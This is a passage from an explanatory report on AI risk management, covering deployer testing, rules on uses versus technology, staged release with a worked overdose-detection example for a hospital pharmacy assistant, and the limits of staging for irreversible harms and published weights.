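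A catalogue of risk measures from the AI Standards Lab, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), supports such a division. It notes that developers' tests can miss abilities that are hard to assess, too costly to verify or hidden because the model refuses to answer. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also concluded that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure. Deployers often understand better how a system will be used and can more easily predict how it will fail in that setting. The catalogue therefore lists encouraging deployers to run their own tests and report serious weaknesses to the developer as one of its measures.

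Wang and colleagues would still allow rules for the technology itself as a last resort, when rules on its uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Help with biological weapons is a good candidate for such a rule, because punishing someone after the harm may be too late. A rule for pharmacies can deal with a wrong dose, so that case doesn't need a rule for the technology.

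Both kinds of rule may still fail to cover the anonymous visitor to the website. If the website offers a general chatbot with no medical purpose, it is probably not a high-risk system, and one person's overdose is not a systemic risk. The visitor's family might be able to sue afterwards, but neither kind of rule would have required anyone to test that conversation beforehand.

### Widening the release in stages

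A developer or provider can also expand the set of environments gradually. In a staged release, a small group of customers gets access first, through a service on which the company can update or switch off every copy. If the company finds no serious problem through monitoring, it admits more customers. Gipiškis and colleagues also describe a related measure, in which the developer requires customers to keep their use within a predefined scope.

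An invented case shows what staging can achieve. Each hospital asks the pharmacy assistant 200 questions a day, of which 20 concern children. Because of an undiscovered fault, 1 in 1,000 answers about children contains a dangerous dose. Staff notice one in five of these, and the software company then needs a week to find the cause and switch the assistant off. If r is the number of dangerous answers a day, q the chance that staff notice each one, and L the delay in days, the average total before the assistant stops is

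N = 1/q + rL

| Hospitals with access | Dangerous answers per day (r) | Average wait until staff notice one | Average total (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 250 days | 5 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 days | 12 |
| 500 | 10 | Half a day | 75 |

Starting with 50 hospitals prevents most of the harm that a full release would cause. Starting with one prevents slightly more, but the company would probably see nothing wrong for months and might widen the release in the meantime. Better monitoring helps at every stage. If a second pharmacist checked every answer about a child and caught every dangerous dose, q would be 1, and the total for 50 hospitals would fall from 12 to 8. If the pharmacist also stopped each dangerous dose before a patient received it, the fault would harm nobody.

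Each stage must also add the right environments, because a year of use on adult wards provides almost no evidence about using a system with children. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend watching publications, online forums and the service itself for new uses. They give the example of a language model that turns out to be good at writing convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or checked its accuracy.

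Under the Code, developers must monitor their model in the products they run themselves. For products run by others, they can use methods such as incident forms, user feedback and searches of public forums. These methods are unlikely to reveal a dosing error that nobody noticed, so the hospital has to examine its own records.

Staged release works badly for harm that is irreversible the first time it happens. In the formula, N is always at least 1, however small the stage or good the monitoring. A hospital can investigate one overdose and prevent the next, though this does not help the first patient. If the first failure starts a pandemic, a fix before the next stage may come too late. The Code lists irreversibility and harm that spreads faster than people can respond among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

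A first stage without incidents is also weak evidence about such events. As with replayed conversations, a trial of a million uses would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million, but a billion uses after full release would produce 100 on average. If the developer admits only vetted users at first, the trial is even less informative, because vetting keeps out the people most likely to attempt an attack.

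Some release stages can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Before such a stage, the developer needs evidence it can gather without waiting for a failure, such as tests showing that the model can't give useful help with a biological weapon even when specialists try hard to get it.
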